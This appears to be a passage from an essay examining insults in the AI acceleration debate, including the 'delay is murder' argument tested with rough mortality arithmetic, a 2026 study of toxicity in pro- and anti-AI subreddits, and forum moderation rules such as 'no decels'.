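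The insults also do less harm in a conversation than in a feed. In *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), a transcript of another live discussion from March 2023, an e/acc speaker insisted that there was some thought behind the memes and that a tweet was too short to do justice to a subtle debate. The musician Grimes told the e/acc speakers that she and they tended to agree in individual conversations. She thought that "extreme anti-doomer takes" might spread well in the short term, in which case the insults attract attention for much the same reason that they fail to settle disagreements.

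Accelerationists can answer that strong language is appropriate if delaying AI amounts to murder, as Andreessen argued. Clarke makes the case with more sympathy for the other side in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*. He understands why accelerationists seem "a little psychopathic" to ordinary people, but would still choose them over the doomers, whose efforts to hold AI back "may lead to more mass graves".

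This is the strongest of the replies, and rough arithmetic shows what it depends on. About 60 million people die each year, and the world population is around 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then result in 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay would save as many lives, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough.

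The calculation ignores future generations, and including them would favour caution. It also assumes that a delay would make AI safer, which accelerationists may well deny. But someone worried about AI risk can accept that people will die because of a delay and still favour it, without being callous or confused. The two sides disagree about how large the risk is and whether waiting reduces it, and calling delay "murder" assumes that the accelerationists are right.

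### Insults in the other direction

Accelerationists receive insults too. Dazed collected several for heavy users of chatbots, including "sloppers", "botlicker" and "second-hand thinker". *e/acc towards what?* objects to its writer being called a decel, but it also describes e/acc as a "gang sign" for "tech bros" and compares joining it to joining the incels. Shear accused the movement of rejecting reality and enriching itself. These remarks also judge people's character, so those who make them can hardly object to "decel" on principle.

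People can also face hostility within their own movement. One effective altruist who opposes slowing AI reported facing a strong backlash after co-founding an AI start-up, and said a well-known member of the movement had publicly called the founder a traitor. Some effective altruists thought this unreasonable. Others defended the anger, though not always the word "traitor", because the founder had previously worked for a research group whose funders cared about AI safety. The founder denied misusing any of that funding.

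*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about hostility on Reddit than anecdotes do. The researchers collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. Fifteen of the subreddits are anti-AI, four are pro-AI, two are places where both sides argue, and four are general forums about AI. r/singularity, one of the general forums, contributed 98,261 posts, of which 30,130 remained after the researchers removed deleted, empty and very short ones.

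r/accelerate is absent, and it was not even among the 74 forums they considered. This may be because they looked for the opposing camps partly with search terms such as "AI art theft", "AI boycott" and "clanker" (an insult for robots), none of which is about how fast AI should develop.

The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Strong criticism of AI did not count unless it became insulting. Three of them labelled 766 posts by hand and used these to test ten automated detectors. The best was the language model GPT-5.4-mini, which found 79% of the posts the humans had labelled toxic. The humans had also labelled about 73% of the posts it flagged as toxic. The researchers then used the model to label the full set.

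| Type of forum | Posts labelled | Toxic posts | What the toxic posts mostly attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People opposed to AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People in favour of AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The data do not support the conclusion that AI's supporters are ruder than its opponents. One forum, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94.3% of the pro-AI posts and had a rate of 37.2%, while the other three pro-AI forums together had a rate of 9.8%. If each forum counts equally, the pro-AI average falls to 25.3%, slightly below the anti-AI average of 27.5%, and the differences between the three types of opinionated forum are not statistically significant. People who defend AI art are also not necessarily accelerationists.

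The large gap between the opinionated forums and the general ones is more secure. It changed little when the researchers left out any single forum, which implies that r/singularity's own rate was not much above 6%. By this measure, posts there were mostly civil, though the people who left for r/accelerate may have felt otherwise.

However, Zhang and colleagues analysed only the titles and text of posts for toxicity, not the comments, where much of the arguing on Reddit happens. They also did not count "decel" or "doomer", and their detector could easily miss such words, for example when someone calls another member a decel in passing. Of the 24 toxic posts it missed in the human-labelled sample, ten used sarcasm or mild derision and two used a label such as "AI bro" in otherwise neutral text.

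The researchers' categories are also too broad to show whether accelerationists are especially hostile to people who want a slowdown. They put attacks on anyone who opposes, boycotts, restricts or criticises AI under "anti-AI people". This is sensible for their purposes, but an insult to Shear and an insult to an artist would usually fall in the same category.

### Who may keep whom out

The study also found that both sides use moderation against each other. In 2023 the moderators of an anti-AI forum announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026 a member of a pro-AI forum asked why it had no bot to ban members of anti-AI forums. Others documented harassment by AI's opponents, including attacks on an independent game developer.

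A forum's right to choose its members is a decent defence of r/accelerate's apparent rule against decels, and people who expect abuse have a good reason to want a place without it. What is probably r/accelerate's description seems to include a rule about what members argue for. Such a rule is fairer than a bot that bans people for the other forums they have joined, since someone may join a forum to disagree with it.

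But this is a defence of excluding people, not of insulting them. Moderators could write that their forum is for people who want AI to develop faster and that arguments for slowing it down belong elsewhere. That rule would keep out the same people, and the artist and the worrier who wants only safety research would know whether they may join, which they can't tell from "no decels".
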